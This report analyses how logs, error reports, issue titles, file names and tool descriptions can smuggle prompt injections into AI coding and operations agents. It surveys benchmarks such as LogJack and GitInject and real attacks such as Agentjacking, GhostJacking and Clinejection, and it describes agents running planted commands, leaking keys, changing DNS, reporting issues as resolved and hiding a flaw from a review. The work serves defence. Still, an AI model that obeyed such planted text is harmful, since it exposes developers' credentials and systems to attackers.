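# Can structured machine signals smuggle instructions into AI agents?

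## What are machine signals, and why might an agent obey one?

An AI agent is a language model that reads inputs, acts through software tools, reads the results and continues. People use agents to repair failing code, investigate outages and review changes that strangers propose to a software project. Much of what an agent reads in that work consists of machine signals, which are outputs that a program produces to report a state, such as build results, log lines, error reports, file names and fields in a web service's reply. Engineers tend to treat these signals as facts about a system, but people outside that system can often control part of what a signal contains. It therefore matters whether those people can steer the agent, and how much influence they keep when a designer filters the signals or restricts what they may contain. Whether any design removes that influence entirely is a version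 of a question that security researchers have asked about ordinary programs since 1973.

Agents already work in places where they receive unsolicited text from strangers. On GitHub, a site for hosting and testing code, a workflow file lists steps that run automatically in response to events in a project. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) counted roughly 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's coding agent as of September 2026, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 that referred to Google's.

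### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The surrounding software combines the standing instructions and the user's request into one text, the prompt, and converts it into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model then generates new tokens, which form either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. When the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of another request, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

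All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call. Each new prompt repeats the whole previous prompt and adds the latest result at the end. A log line that the agent fetched at step 3 is therefore still in the prompt at step 40, unless the software has compressed the conversation to save space.

Machine signals reach an agent as observations from its environment. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, separates observations from the other contents of the context window: the developer's rules, the user's request, and the agent's own earlier messages and actions. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against such attacks, treats observations as the only part from outside the agent's trust boundary, but there are exceptions. Tool names and descriptions enter the window before any tool runs, and *SPA* (2026)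 counts them as a separate attack surface. Isbarov and colleagues also found agents that loaded a configuration file from a stranger's proposed change and gave it the same authority as the operator's instructions.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The software labels each item in the prompt. In Codex, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant, from highest to lowest priority, and tool output has its own item type. But the model receives these labels as tokens in the same sequence as everything else.

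*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A programmer can give a database engine the query and a user's value separately, and the engine then never interprets the value as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. David C thinks this weakness may never get the complete fix that databases got. Telephone networks also got a complete fix for a similar flaw. Control signals once shared the line with callers' voices, so whistling could operate the switch until a redesign moved the signals to a separate channel, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts.

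This shared stream makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, a model reads data containing planted text and follows that text as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker gives the text directly to the model, from indirect injection, where the text waits in a web page, a document or a tool response. Injection through a machine signal is always indirect.

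There is some evidence that models can internally mistake tool output for user text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on the internal activations of four models. They used identical web prose under different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When the researchers relabelled user messages from real conversations as tool output, the classifiers still gave a 76 to 88% probability that the messages were user text. In a separate run of 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the command stayed fixed and only its wrapping varied. Attempts with the lowest "user" score succeeded 2% of the time and those with the highest 70%. The four models are mid-sized, at 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate roles better.

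Role confusion probably does not explain everything about machine signals, because a repair step in an error report can sound like an error report rather than a user. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs, and eight models ran them at rates from 0 to 86%. One model justified its action with the words "The resolution is documented in the logs". It had apparently recognized the text as log content and acted on it for that reason. Shah observes that models differ in whether they treat operational text as instructions or as information, and considers this separate from resistance to injection, because an agent that runs every command it finds in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

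A designer also can't just forbid the agent to follow anything in a tool's output. *RAISED* gives the example of a service that requires a code from the user's inbox before it confirms a request. An agent that ignores that instruction cannot finish the job.

### Format and authorship

A machine signal looks trustworthy because a program emitted it. A small example from MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses, shows where that inference fails.

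A web application expects a whole number, and a user sends the words "twenty-one". The conversion routine cannot parse them and raises an exception, a signal that an operation failed. The code that handles the exception writes a log entry with the level INFO, the phrase "Failed to parse val=" and the user's input, unchanged. Later, someone asks an agent why requests are failing. The agent fetches the log, and the loop appends the entry to the agent's prompt.

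The entry's format is genuine, the program did write it, and an error of that kind did occur. But a stranger chose the last few words, and nothing in the entry marks where the program's text stops and the stranger's begins. With a longer input, the stranger could have written a paragraph. Shah describes the same route into the logs of cloud services and stresses that a stranger needs no permissions, only an input that triggers an error, because error messages typically include whatever caused them.

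The problem is worse if the input contains a line break. In MITRE's example, the text after the break becomes a second entry, which falsely records that a user logged out. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) shows the same trick with a login form, where a crafted user name produces a false warning that the administrator failed to log in. Programmers can prevent the forged entry by escaping line breaks, which means writing them as visible symbols. But the stranger's words remain in the first entry, where a language model can still read them.

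It therefore matters who determined each part of a signal. Records of an agent's behaviour can also leave this out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a flat log may record that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

Instructions in machine-format fields also appear on live websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 injections. Of these, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, the metadata that a server sends ahead of a page and that visitors almost never see. The site operators had put them there themselves. The researchers counted every header match as genuine, on the assumption that such phrases do not belong in a standard header.

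### Two ways to steer

How an outsider can use a signal depends partly on what its fields accept. A free-text field accepts any string up to a length limit. A typed field accepts only values from a declared set, such as true or false, a bounded integer or a fixed list of choices. Software documentation sometimes classifies fields differently. GitHub's *Available contexts*, which lists the data available to a workflow, gives the type "string" to a field that is typed by this definition, because its only valid values are "branch" and "tag".

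An attacker can hide an instruction in a field if the field has room for words, or for something the model will read as words. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction.

An attacker can also put a false value in a valid field. Suppose a user has told an agent to merge a change if the tests pass, and the build is marked successful although the tests never ran. The agent follows the plan and merges the change, and there is no injected text for a filter to find. This is branch steering, which means making an agent take a harmful path already in its plan by falsifying what it observes. The forged login warning works the same way if the agent's task is to lock accounts after failed logins. That warning arrived through free text, so a free-text field can carry either kind of attack.

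*LivePI* likewise lists a forged tool output separately from an instruction override. *SPA* instead classifies injections by consequence. An injection may change which tools the agent calls, or it may pass values the attacker chose to tools the agent would have called anyway. False observations can do both. A false status changes the next call, and a false branch name can become the argument of a delete command.

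A model that told roles apart perfectly would be protected from the hidden instruction but not from the false status. Tool outputs, in the phrase of Ye and colleagues, "should inform but not command", so the model would ignore the instruction but still act on the status as information.

### A build result, field by field

From here on, the running example is the seven-field record that a build service returns after it compiles a proposed change and runs the tests.

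| Field | Kind | Permitted values | Who can influence it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | typed | four choices: success, failure, cancelled, skipped | anyone whose code runs in the build, through the exit code |
| Exit code | typed | 0 to 255 | anyone whose code runs in the build |
| Duration | typed | 32-bit integer | the same people, by adding or removing work; machine load adds noise |
| Commit hash | typed | 160 bits, written as 40 hexadecimal digits | the author of the change, by trial and error |
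| Branch name | free text | up to 100 characters from 64 symbols | whoever names the branch |
| Failing test's file name | free text | up to 255 bytes | whoever adds or renames the test file |
| Log tail | free text | last 4,096 bytes of the log | authors of the code and its dependencies; anyone whose input the program logs |

An exit code is the number a program returns when it stops. According to a copy of GitHub's documentation on Hugging Face, GitHub sets an action's status to success if the exit code is zero and to failure if it is any other integer. Code that runs in the build can therefore choose between success and failure, but the other two of the four statuses depend on the service.

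The commit hash is a fingerprint that the version-control system computes from the change. The person making the change cannot set the hash directly, but can alter something trivial, such as the commit message, and recompute the hash until a few digits match the ones they want. Each additional digit multiplies the expected work by sixteen.

Outsiders can put instructions in a branch name. GitHub's *Script injections* warns that branch names can be "quite flexible in terms of their permitted content" and lists titles, labels, messages and email addresses among the other fields that outsiders can fill. The warning concerns strings that a command shell might execute, but the same strings reach an agent. For an unmerged proposal, GitHub's `ref_name` and `head_ref` are both strings that name a branch, but only `head_ref` lets an outsider choose the words. It holds the contributor's own branch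 name, while `ref_name` holds the proposal's number followed by "/merge", which GitHub generates.

Isbarov and colleagues assume an attacker who can only post comments and propose changes from a separate copy of the project. The attacker cannot write to the project's main branch, read its secrets or administer anything, but can still name a branch and test files, write the commit and supply the code that the build runs. If the service builds such proposals without a maintainer's approval, a stranger can influence all seven fields, though some only coarsely.

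Several of these fields can act as covert channels, which are paths that carry information although they weren't meant for communication, or not for that content. Lampson (1973) introduced the term in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* while examining how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program leaking the data to its owner. For example, the owner has to see the customer's bill, so the program can encode secrets in it. A strict format reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it is much harder. If the owner pays for the computing, the program can also encode information in how long it runs, which the build record lists in its duration field. Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel and reserved "covert" for effects such as system load. Later usage is broader. The entry for *covert storage channel* from NIST, the US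 standards agency, covers any case where one party writes to a location that another later reads, directly or indirectly, which includes a log.

Lampson worried about secrets leaking out, whereas the danger here is that an attacker could influence the agent. NIST's *covert channel* entry also assumes "two cooperating entities", a sender and a receiver who both want the message to arrive and can agree on a code beforehand. An attacker usually has no such arrangement with an agent, so must either write in a language the model already reads or pick a value that already has a meaning in the agent's plan.

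## Do agents follow instructions planted in logs and error reports?

In tests, agents often follow instructions planted in logs and error reports. How often depends on the model, the operator's instructions and the attacker's wording. The most detailed figures come from LogJack, Shah's benchmark of commands planted in cloud logs. Since then, Tenet Security, a startup that works on protecting companies from compromised agents, has used forged error reports to make coding agents run its code. It has also made an agent redirect a website's traffic through text planted in a firewall log.

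### The LogJack tests

Shah wrote 42 samples of log content and stored them in Amazon's cloud among realistic surrounding text. Thirty-two carry an attack, and the other ten are benign controls containing either ordinary errors or reports of resolved incidents that still list the completed repair steps. Of the 42 samples, 17 are application logs, 8 are error reports, 8 are build output, 6 are logs from small programs that Amazon runs on demand, and 3 come from a cloud account's audit trail. The build output is the same kind of text as the log tail in the running example.

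One attack sample begins with a plausible permission error, then offers a "resolution", supposedly from a numbered operating procedure, that is a command giving a production service much broader rights. Other samples are meant to copy data out of the account, change settings or create new resources. Six are meant to achieve remote code execution, where the victim's machine runs a program the attacker chose. Shah also graded the samples by disguise. The obvious ones contain phrases such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", the disguised ones imitate the language of operations manuals, and the obfuscated ones split a command across lines or hide it in structured data.

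The test agent had three tools for reading records and two for issuing commands. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing harmful ran. Shah gave the agent one of three standing prompts:

- The active prompt described a debugging assistant that can run commands "to investigate and fix issues".
- The passive prompt added an order to report findings and execute no fixes.
- The encouraged prompt told the agent to execute a fix directly once it had identified one.

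Each of eight models met each sample five times under each prompt, which makes 160 attack trials per model and prompt.

Shah's hijack rate is the share of these trials in which the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The influence rate is the share in which the agent issued any dangerous command, planted or not. In the table, every column except the last refers to the active prompt.

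| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Dangerous command on benign logs | Noticed the injection | Hijack rate, passive prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
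| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% | 0% |

The order not to execute fixes cut the share of trials in which GPT-4o ran the planted command from about half to zero, and only Llama still ran it often. But an agent under that order writes a report instead of repairing anything, and the report can pass the planted fix on to whoever reads it next. Shah did not score what the reports recommended.

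The six code-execution samples worked on six of the eight models under the active prompt. Llama and Gemini ran the attacker's code in 29 of 30 trials each, GPT-4o in 22, Devstral in 15, Qwen in 8 and Kimi in 5. Neither Claude model ran it under any prompt. It's a little surprising that models did not resist these samples more than the rest. Gemini's rate was 97% here, against 54% over all attacks. One reason may be that some of the samples resemble ordinary maintenance. For example, one is a crash report that lists a corrupted software library as the cause and downloading a replacement as the recommended fix. The two rates may not be comparable, though, because Shah does not state whether a code-execution trial also required a word-for-word match to count as a success.

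The encouraged prompt raised the count for five of those six models but lowered it for Llama, from 29 to 19. Shah does not explain the drop.

### Noticing an attack and still running commands

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 trials. Shah describes these as investigation and repair commands that the model generated itself under the influence of the injected text, and concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities.

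The benign controls support that reading for Sonnet, which issued no dangerous commands in 50 control trials. They support it less for Claude Opus 4.6, which issued dangerous commands in 16% of the attack trials and 18% of the benign ones. Opus may tend to issue such commands when debugging, even without an attack. The attacks still had some effect on Opus, since 14 of its 25 dangerous commands were the planted ones.

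Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized one sample as suspicious, removed the web address where the planted command would have sent data, and then executed the rest, which changed a setting in a production system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". It would not count as a hijack, because the command Gemini executed no longer matched the planted one.

A model can notice an attack and still act on it, probably because it still has a task to finish. The user wants the fault repaired, and the log entry remains in the prompt, including its claims about what broke and which component caused it. The model can reject the command in that entry but still treat the false diagnosis as an observation.

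Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of the benign samples, which contained no attack. An attacker hardly needs to disguise instructions to a model that repeats repair steps whenever it reads them.

### How a log format disguises an instruction

Shah also sent every record to guardrails, which are separate classifiers that scan text for attacks. The guardrails recorded verdicts but blocked nothing, so they did not affect the rates above. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attacks, the one containing "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also caught one attack and wrongly flagged a benign sample. Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's guardrail does not inspect tool results, so it has no score. Shah's conclusion that log formatting defeats the guardrails of all three large cloud providers is too broad, because only Microsoft's and Google's inspected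 the records.

According to Shah, the same guardrails detected the same commands without the log formatting. The attacker had not encoded or hidden anything. Shah argues that developers train these classifiers on blunt phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Timestamps, severity levels and service names make the surrounding text look like routine operations, so the classifier is less likely to flag commands there.

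The disguised samples are more effective because little in their wording marks them as attacks. Real error reports also recommend commands, and real operations teams number their procedures, so a debugging agent has to be able to use such advice. GPT-4o did not follow the instructions in one obvious sample in any of five runs, but it followed those in a disguised sample in all five.

Google told Shah that its reward programme for security flaws does not cover bypasses of its guardrails, however serious the bypass. Shah had more success with checks on the agent's output, because a command that grants administrator rights is recognizable whichever log it came from. However, the study gives no detection rates for those checks.

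### How far the LogJack rates carry

Shah wrote all the samples by hand, graded their difficulty by personal judgement, and used unvalidated text patterns to identify dangerous commands. These patterns can miss harmful commands with unusual wording. They can also count harmless checks as dangerous, which matters for Sonnet's 31 trials. Shah did not test any production agents. The test agent could propose any shell command, but real agents may have narrower tools, so Shah treats the results as an upper bound on the damage for agents with tighter limits.

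The rates are also less precise than reported. Shah gives Sonnet's 0% a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.3%, calculated as if the 160 trials were independent. But the trials consist of 32 samples with five runs each, and all five runs of a sample can have the same result, as GPT-4o's did in both examples above. If that always happened, the 160 trials would be equivalent to only 32 independent ones, and the upper end of Sonnet's interval would rise to about 11%.

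In another respect, the benchmark may be too easy on the models, because Shah did not rewrite a sample after a model refused it, whereas a real attacker could. The tests ran on 9 and 10 April 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

### A forged error report in Sentry

Tenet Security announced an attack on coding agents in June 2026 and named it "Agentjacking". It uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. The Hacker News (2026) sets out the sequence:

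1. The attacker finds a website's Data Source Name, a key that lets an application send errors to Sentry. The key permits writing but not reading, and websites publish it in their own code.
2. The attacker uses the key to post an invented error. The application doesn't have to fail, and the attacker needs no other credential.
3. The error's message field, and the names of some accompanying fields, contain markdown, a simple notation for headings and code blocks. Agents fetch errors from Sentry through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects agents to outside tools. In Sentry's reply, the attacker's markdown turns into a section that looks the same as Sentry's own template.
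4. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, and the agent fetches the invented error with the others.
5. The agent follows the "Resolution" in the error and runs the attacker's code with all of the developer's rights.

In *Agentjacking is operational* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells code review, the resolution is a command that downloads and runs a software package. The package can then reach whatever the developer can, including cloud keys and access tokens.

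The third step resembles the forged log entry in MITRE's example, but uses a heading instead of a line break. Shah's attacker must first get the application to log an error. Tenet's attacker can skip this step because Sentry's key is meant to let outsiders' browsers write directly to the error store.

Tenet's researchers also told the agents to disregard untrusted data, but the agents ran the code anyway, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. Two added sentences stopped most models in LogJack, but they gave a different kind of instruction. "Do not execute any fixes" forbids a kind of action, so an agent can comply without knowing where any text came from. To disregard untrusted data, the agent must first recognize it as untrusted, and the forged error arrives in a reply from a service that the developer chose to connect.

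### What the 85% and the 2,388 count

Tenet's two headline figures are a success rate of 85% and a total of 2,388 exposed organizations. They measure different things but are easy to conflate. For example, in the summary at the top of its post, Hyrax wrote that Tenet confirmed 85% exploitation "across 2,388 exposed orgs".

For each of the 2,388 organizations, Tenet found a working key that would accept a forged error. Hyrax reports that Tenet found these organizations passively, through search engines for internet-connected systems and searches of public code. Websites that use Sentry normally publish a key, so the total probably depends a good deal on how widely Tenet searched. It may include organizations with no agent, and it does not measure how many connect a coding agent to Sentry or how many let that agent run commands without asking.

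The 85% comes from a much smaller test, and accounts of that test differ. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) refers to more than 100 agents that acted on injected errors, while The Hacker News reports that Tenet tested the attack against more than 100 organizations. At a success rate of 85%, 100 agents acting would mean about 118 attempts, whereas 100 organizations tested would mean about 85 successes. Neither The Hacker News nor Infosecurity Magazine gives the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent. It's also unclear how Tenet counted forged errors that no agent opened. The figure is good evidence that the attack often works against popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but it can't be used to rank them or be compared with a LogJack rate.

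Unlike LogJack, Tenet reports confirmed execution at organizations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. These organizations had presumably set up the agents for their own work, with whatever restrictions they chose. Tenet calls the testing "controlled", which leaves unclear how much the organizations knew in advance.

Tenet's further claim that the attack is invisible to every security control is too strong. Antivirus software and firewalls may well miss the attack, because each step uses access that somebody granted. But a developer who has to approve every command can refuse the attacker's, and Tenet itself recommended such approval two months later.

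### Sentry's reply

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry agreed that the problem existed but described it as "technically not defensible" and left the underlying cause in place. Instead, it added a filter that blocks one specific string. An attacker could get past this filter by rewording the text.

Sentry has a point about the forged errors. Visitors' browsers need the key to report real crashes, so the key has to be public, and anyone who holds it can report a crash that never happened. But Sentry controls how its server presents an error to an agent. It could stop a message from creating headings, or mark which words came from outside, so that the resolution no longer looked like Sentry's own. An agent might still obey the text, since the models LogJack tested obeyed many commands that appeared as plain log text.

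Sentry's *Security*, the security notes for the MCP server, names prompt injection as a risk. The first countermeasure it lists is to validate the parameters that a tool receives. That check applies to what the agent sends to Sentry, but the forged error is in what Sentry sends back.

### Blocked requests that still reach an agent

On 9 August 2026, Tenet presented three more attacks at the hacking conference DEF CON under the name "GhostJacking". The first goes through Cloudflare, a company that carries about a fifth of web traffic and filters out hostile requests for its customers. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* gives the fullest account.

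The attacker sends a web request that Cloudflare's firewall will block. The request's User-Agent header, a free-text field in which a browser normally identifies itself, contains text that imitates a finding from a security scanner. The firewall correctly blocks the request and logs it word for word. Later, an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent reads the fake finding and tries to resolve it by changing the site's DNS records, which determine the machines that browsers and mail servers contact. The agent then reports the issue as resolved, but the site's web and email traffic can now go to the attacker.

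The second attack uses Datadog, a monitoring service. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys exposed on the web. An attacker with one of these keys can plant a fake alert that recommends a diagnostic command. Claude Code ran the command and leaked cloud credentials.

In the third attack, one agent passes the instruction to another. Sentry has its own agent, Seer, which analyses errors. When a coding agent queries Sentry about a forged error, Seer reads the error first and returns an analysis that presents the attacker's fix as Seer's own conclusion. The coding agent trusts the analysis and runs the code. An agent that only writes reports, like those under Shah's passive prompt, can therefore cause harm without executing anything harmful itself. The instruction is also harder to trace to the attacker, because Seer did write the analysis that contains it.

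Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that 42% of Fortune 500 companies run Cloudflare and 48% run Datadog. These figures count customers, so they don't support the article's opening claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The attack also needs an agent that reads the logs and has permission to change something. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organizations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies. All the GhostJacking demonstrations were laboratory tests, and PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a case in production.

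Tenet's advice includes denying agents outbound network access by default. This would stop the Sentry and Datadog attacks at the point where the agent downloads the attacker's package. It would do less against the Cloudflare attack, which needs no download. Its harmful step is a call to Cloudflare's own interface, which an agent that manages Cloudflare settings must be able to access.

### One model at 0% and at 90%

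The Cloudflare attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never ran a planted command in LogJack.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Shah's 0% figure includes only exact copies of the planted command, while Tenet's demonstration counts any call that changes the DNS records, however the agent words it. But Sonnet still reached only 19.4% on Shah's looser measure, so scoring can't explain most of the difference. Sample size might explain a little more. If "nine times out of ten" means ten runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, and even 55% is far above any rate Sonnet reached in LogJack.

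The agents differed too. Claude Code comes with its own standing instructions and tools, while Shah's agent had a short prompt and five simple tools. In the Cloudflare case, the agent also changed a setting through a tool meant for that, so it didn't need to run a suspicious shell command.

The largest difference is probably how Shah and Tenet chose their text. Shah's rate is an average over 32 samples that did not change in response to the models. Tenet's is the rate for one attack it selected for a public demonstration. Tenet has also described a way to improve an attack automatically, in which one AI session attacks another, with memory switched off so that neither knows about the other. Each time the target refused, "its refusal revealed the wording it would accept", as Tenet put it in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. This continued until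 the target ran the attack. Tenet does not say there whether it produced the Cloudflare text this way. A real attacker could use the same method on a private copy of the agent, as often as necessary, and send only the version that works. A low rate on fixed samples therefore gives an operator little assurance against an attacker who can test and revise the text beforehand.

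## Can a file name, branch name or field name carry an instruction?

A name can carry an instruction if its field has room for a sentence. In 2026, two security researchers showed that they could take over coding agents through the titles of GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed code changes). There is less evidence that names with stricter rules, such as branch names and tool names, can carry instructions.

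A name can also do harm without the model following any instruction in it. If a script pastes the name into a shell command, the shell may execute part of it. An agent can use the name only as an identifier, for example to install a package, and get something that belongs to an attacker.

### What the labels permit

Most of these fields have loose rules about what text they can contain, though developers tend to think of them as labels. In the table, a JSON key is the name of a value in JSON, a common text format for structured data. PyPI and npm are the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages.

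| Label | What it permits | Who can set it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue or pull-request title | one line of ordinary text, up to 256 characters on GitHub | anyone with a GitHub account, if the project accepts outside contributions |
| Branch name | no spaces or control characters, but most other punctuation | whoever creates the branch, including a stranger in a separate copy of the project |
| File name | on Linux, up to 255 bytes of anything except a slash or a null byte, so even line breaks | the author of the change |
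| JSON key | any string | usually the program's developer |
| Tool or parameter name | usually letters, digits and underscores | whoever runs the tool server |
| Package name | on PyPI and npm, letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, with no spaces | anyone with an email address, if the name is free |

Banning spaces does little to keep words out, because a language model can read words joined by hyphens or underscores. In the running example, the branch name has room for about 15 such words and the test file's name for about 40. If an agent only needs to tell files apart, a designer can remove the words by replacing the file names with index numbers.

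Some programs also use outside data as JSON keys, as in the forged Sentry errors.

### An issue title in Cline's project

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a GitHub workflow in which Claude Opus 4.5 responded to new issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) found that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this workflow by opening an issue. Claude could run shell commands, and the workflow inserted the issue's title directly into its prompt.

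Khan wrote a title of about 200 characters that imitated a tool's error message. According to this message, Claude had to install a helper package before using GitHub's command-line program, and should then carry on with the issue. The package's address began with the name of Cline's own project but could point to code in a stranger's copy of it. Installing an npm package can automatically run a script from it, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code first. Claude installed the package in every attempt in Khan's mirror of the repository, though Khan doesn't say how many there were.

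The workflow gave the agent few secrets worth stealing, but the agent could write to a cache that Cline's nightly release job also read. An attacker could fill that cache with junk until GitHub deleted the legitimate entries, then replace them with malicious ones. The release job would load these the next night and expose its publishing credentials, which also worked for Cline's main releases. A single issue title could therefore have led to malware in an update for every user with automatic updates on.

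Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no reply from Cline and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow the same day but revoked the wrong npm credential. On 17 February, someone used the credential that still worked to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that this version was available for about eight hours.

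It's uncertain whether the intruder got in through an issue title. Khan found signs of a poisoned cache in nightly builds from around the start of February, and considers the issue agent the most obvious route. Plushcap's summary of Cline's post-mortem also traces the vulnerability to that agent's workflow. But SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder stole the credential. The February incident is therefore only a probable case of the attack, though Khan's tests are good evidence that it works.

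### A pull-request title that leaked keys

In *Comment and Control*, Guan (2026) attacked Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed changes for security flaws. The tool inserted the pull request's title into its prompt unchanged and placed no limit on which commands Claude could run. Guan wrote a title that appeared to end its section of the prompt and then asked Claude to run commands that list running programs and their settings. Claude ran them and returned the output as a "security finding", which the tool posted on the pull request. The finding included an Anthropic key and a GitHub access token.

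Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and blocked the command Guan had used to read the keys, but Guan points out that another command reads the same data. Anthropic also said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows that run on a stranger's pull request, so the theft works only where a project has relaxed that rule.

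Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University then attacked agents from Google and GitHub. Google's agent published its own key after reading an issue with a malicious title and follow-up comments. The attack on GitHub's Copilot used hidden text in the body of an issue, so it doesn't show that titles can carry instructions. Guan describes successful demonstrations but gives no success rates.

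### GitInject and the text that agents refused

Isbarov and colleagues built a test system, GitInject, whose results seem to conflict with Khan's and Guan's. For each run, it creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, submits the attacker's text and checks what changed in the repository. Some attacks are meant to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, which doesn't change the repository, so a language model graded those reviews and the researchers checked its grades.

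Isbarov and colleagues tried 11 attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran every combination of attack, workflow and model five times, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result. Of the 23 pairs of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model.

The researchers put instructions in the bodies of issues and pull requests but did not test titles. Excluding an attack that only runs up the owner's bill, six of nine models refused every instruction. The six included all three Claude models, which refused even in an issue workflow that, much like Cline's, anyone could trigger and that did not restrict the agent's tools.

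The difference between a title and a body probably doesn't explain this, because both end up in the same prompt. The requests differed more. In the issue workflow, Isbarov and colleagues asked the agent to post an access token or list private repositories, under the pretext of an audit or a routine diagnosis. Khan asked the agent to install software, which is ordinary work for a coding agent. Khan also used Opus 4.5, which was not among the Claude models in GitInject.

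The nature of the request can't be the whole explanation, though, since the request in Guan's title was quite suspicious and still worked. There were also only five runs, and Isbarov and colleagues calculate that zero successes in five is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%.

One GitInject experiment used a log like the one in the running example. The researchers submitted a change with a failing test whose error message listed supposed deployment steps. The project had an agent that repairs failed builds after reading their logs. When the project owner's account submitted the change, Claude followed the steps in all five runs and moved a release label to unreviewed code. The agent never started when an outside account submitted it, because the workflow checks a field that GitHub leaves empty for changes from outside copies of the project. The researchers therefore dropped the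 attack from their results.

Simulated tests can easily miss details like this. The researchers also ran 69 comparable attack attempts in AgentDojo, a benchmark that imitates an agent's tools. Of the 14 that succeeded on GitHub, 10 failed in AgentDojo.

### File names that give text authority

The most effective attack in GitInject relied on a file name that contains no instruction. Coding agents read the project owner's guidance from files with fixed names, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's agent, AGENTS.md for OpenAI's and GEMINI.md for Google's. If a stranger's proposed change contains such a file, the agent's software loads it as the operator's instructions.

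The researchers compared the same text in such a file and in the body of a pull request. Among the seven models that followed at least one malicious file, the attack worked only from the file in 10 of 14 comparisons. Wording made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all 20 paraphrases of two attacks when they were in the file and none when they were in the body.

In one of these attacks, the change contained a weak comparison of security tokens, and the file included a claim that a separate team reviewed such comparisons. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but reported it when the file was absent. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the malicious files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the test, did not.

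Deleting every file that ends in ".md" before the agent starts cut the number of successful attacks from nine to three, but it also prevented the agent from completing one of five legitimate review tasks. This defence depends on knowing every name that the agent's software treats specially, and providers keep adding more. Google's agent, for example, also loads custom commands from files in another format, and the researchers did not test whether attacks could use those files.

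### Tool names, defaults and descriptions

In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked what the operator of one malicious MCP server could do with its tools' names and descriptions. They tried to make agents finish the user's task and then, in one extra call, send the user's request and another server's reply to the attacker's logging tool.

The researchers put a short reference to the logging tool in a tool's name, a parameter's name, a parameter's default value and the tool's description, one at a time. With GPT-4o on 160 GitHub tasks, the reference triggered the extra call most often when it was in the description.

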